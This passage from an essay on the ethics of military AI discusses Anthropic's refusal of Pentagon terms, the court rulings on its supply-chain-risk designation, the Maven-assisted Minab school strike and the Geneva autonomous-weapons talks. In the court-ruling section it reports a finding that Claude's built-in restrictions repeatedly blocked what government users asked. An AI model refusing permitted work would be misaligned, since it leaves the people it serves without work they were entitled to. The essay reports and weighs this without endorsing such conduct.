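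Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is harder to resolve with better technology. The American government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, and more reliable AI would do this better. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". A consequentialist can share his fear of what a government might do with such power, while a deontologist may think that the surveillance wrongs the people being watched even if nobody misuses the results. The deontologist will also want to know why he supports lawful surveillance of foreigners. One possible answer is that a government that watches its own citizens can weaken the people who are supposed to control it.

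Before Amodei refused, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Common Dreams reported. This is an argument about authority more than results. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said that his two limits concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations.

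That is a fair distinction. A chemist who refuses to make poison gas isn't telling the army how to fight. It also isn't enough for the Pentagon to say that it wants only lawful uses, since a person may reasonably refuse to help with something legal but wrong. But a chemist has no control over a shell after delivering it, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. An officer who relies on Claude during an operation has good reason to want to know beforehand what it will refuse.

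### The two court rulings

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August. According to Gellis and Masnick (2026), the court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

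The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority said that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority thought the department had ample reason to fear that Claude might not perform as needed. It held that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions about regulating AI.

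In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The courts are deciding what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether the supplier was right to refuse.

The refusal had mixed results. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within days. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has also used Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon changed to another provider. The refusal therefore didn't keep AI out of the war, though Anthropic had never said it should. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals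 court. Glover hoped for this kind of effect when he wrote that acts of moral independence weaken social pressure.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's refusal. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a successor to the project that Google's staff had protested against. The system, which the American software company Palantir supplies, combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

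One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, so accounts of the cause rely on leaks and outside investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says the inquiry also blamed reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had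 recommended the school as a target. According to O'Connor, former officials say the AI systems used in the war largely did what they were programmed to do. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision.

These accounts can mostly be true at once. Software can work as its makers intended and still recommend striking a school if its records list the building as a military site. An officer who then approves the strike without checking has also made a mistake.

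If a person did approve the strike, Minab isn't a case of Sparrow's responsibility gap, because there are plenty of people to hold responsible, including whoever should have updated the record, whoever cut the staff and whoever approved the target. The danger is that each of them will blame the others or the software. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most, because an army can't learn from its mistakes without doing so.

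The strike also shows a weakness in some proposed safeguards. Galliott suggested programming autonomous weapons with the locations of schools and hospitals so that the weapons won't attack those places. That would have saved the children in Minab only if somebody had recorded that the building was a school. Arkin's robot, which waits for certainty, could make the same mistake if it relied on an outdated record.

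People make such errors without AI too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. To compare Maven's error rate with people's, we would need an honest count from the Pentagon of how many of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target.

The speed of the campaign is a more definite reason for concern. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Officers had presumably examined many of them before the war, but Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is now so short that mistakes are certain. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. After nine months the United States had not won, and in July its commander in the region reportedly said he had nearly run out of targets. To defend the strikes, a consequentialist has to show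 what they achieved, and the speed of the software isn't evidence of that.

### The talks in Geneva

If each government builds autonomous weapons because it expects its rivals to, a treaty could give all of them a reason to stop. Countries had discussed one for more than a decade when they met in Geneva in November 2026. On 21 November they agreed to spend two more years working out possible rules, without deciding whether these would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News reports that before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but their proposal failed.

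The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Campaigners called the new mandate watered down. The campaigners have the better case, because the countries most able to build the weapons have promised nothing.

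In the second table, the home country should refrain only if its rival has less than a one-in-three chance of building. A nonbinding text would do little to lower a government's estimate of that chance. A binding treaty could do more if inspectors could check that countries obeyed it, but checking is harder for autonomous weapons than for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a software update could turn a drone that needs an operator's approval into one that doesn't.
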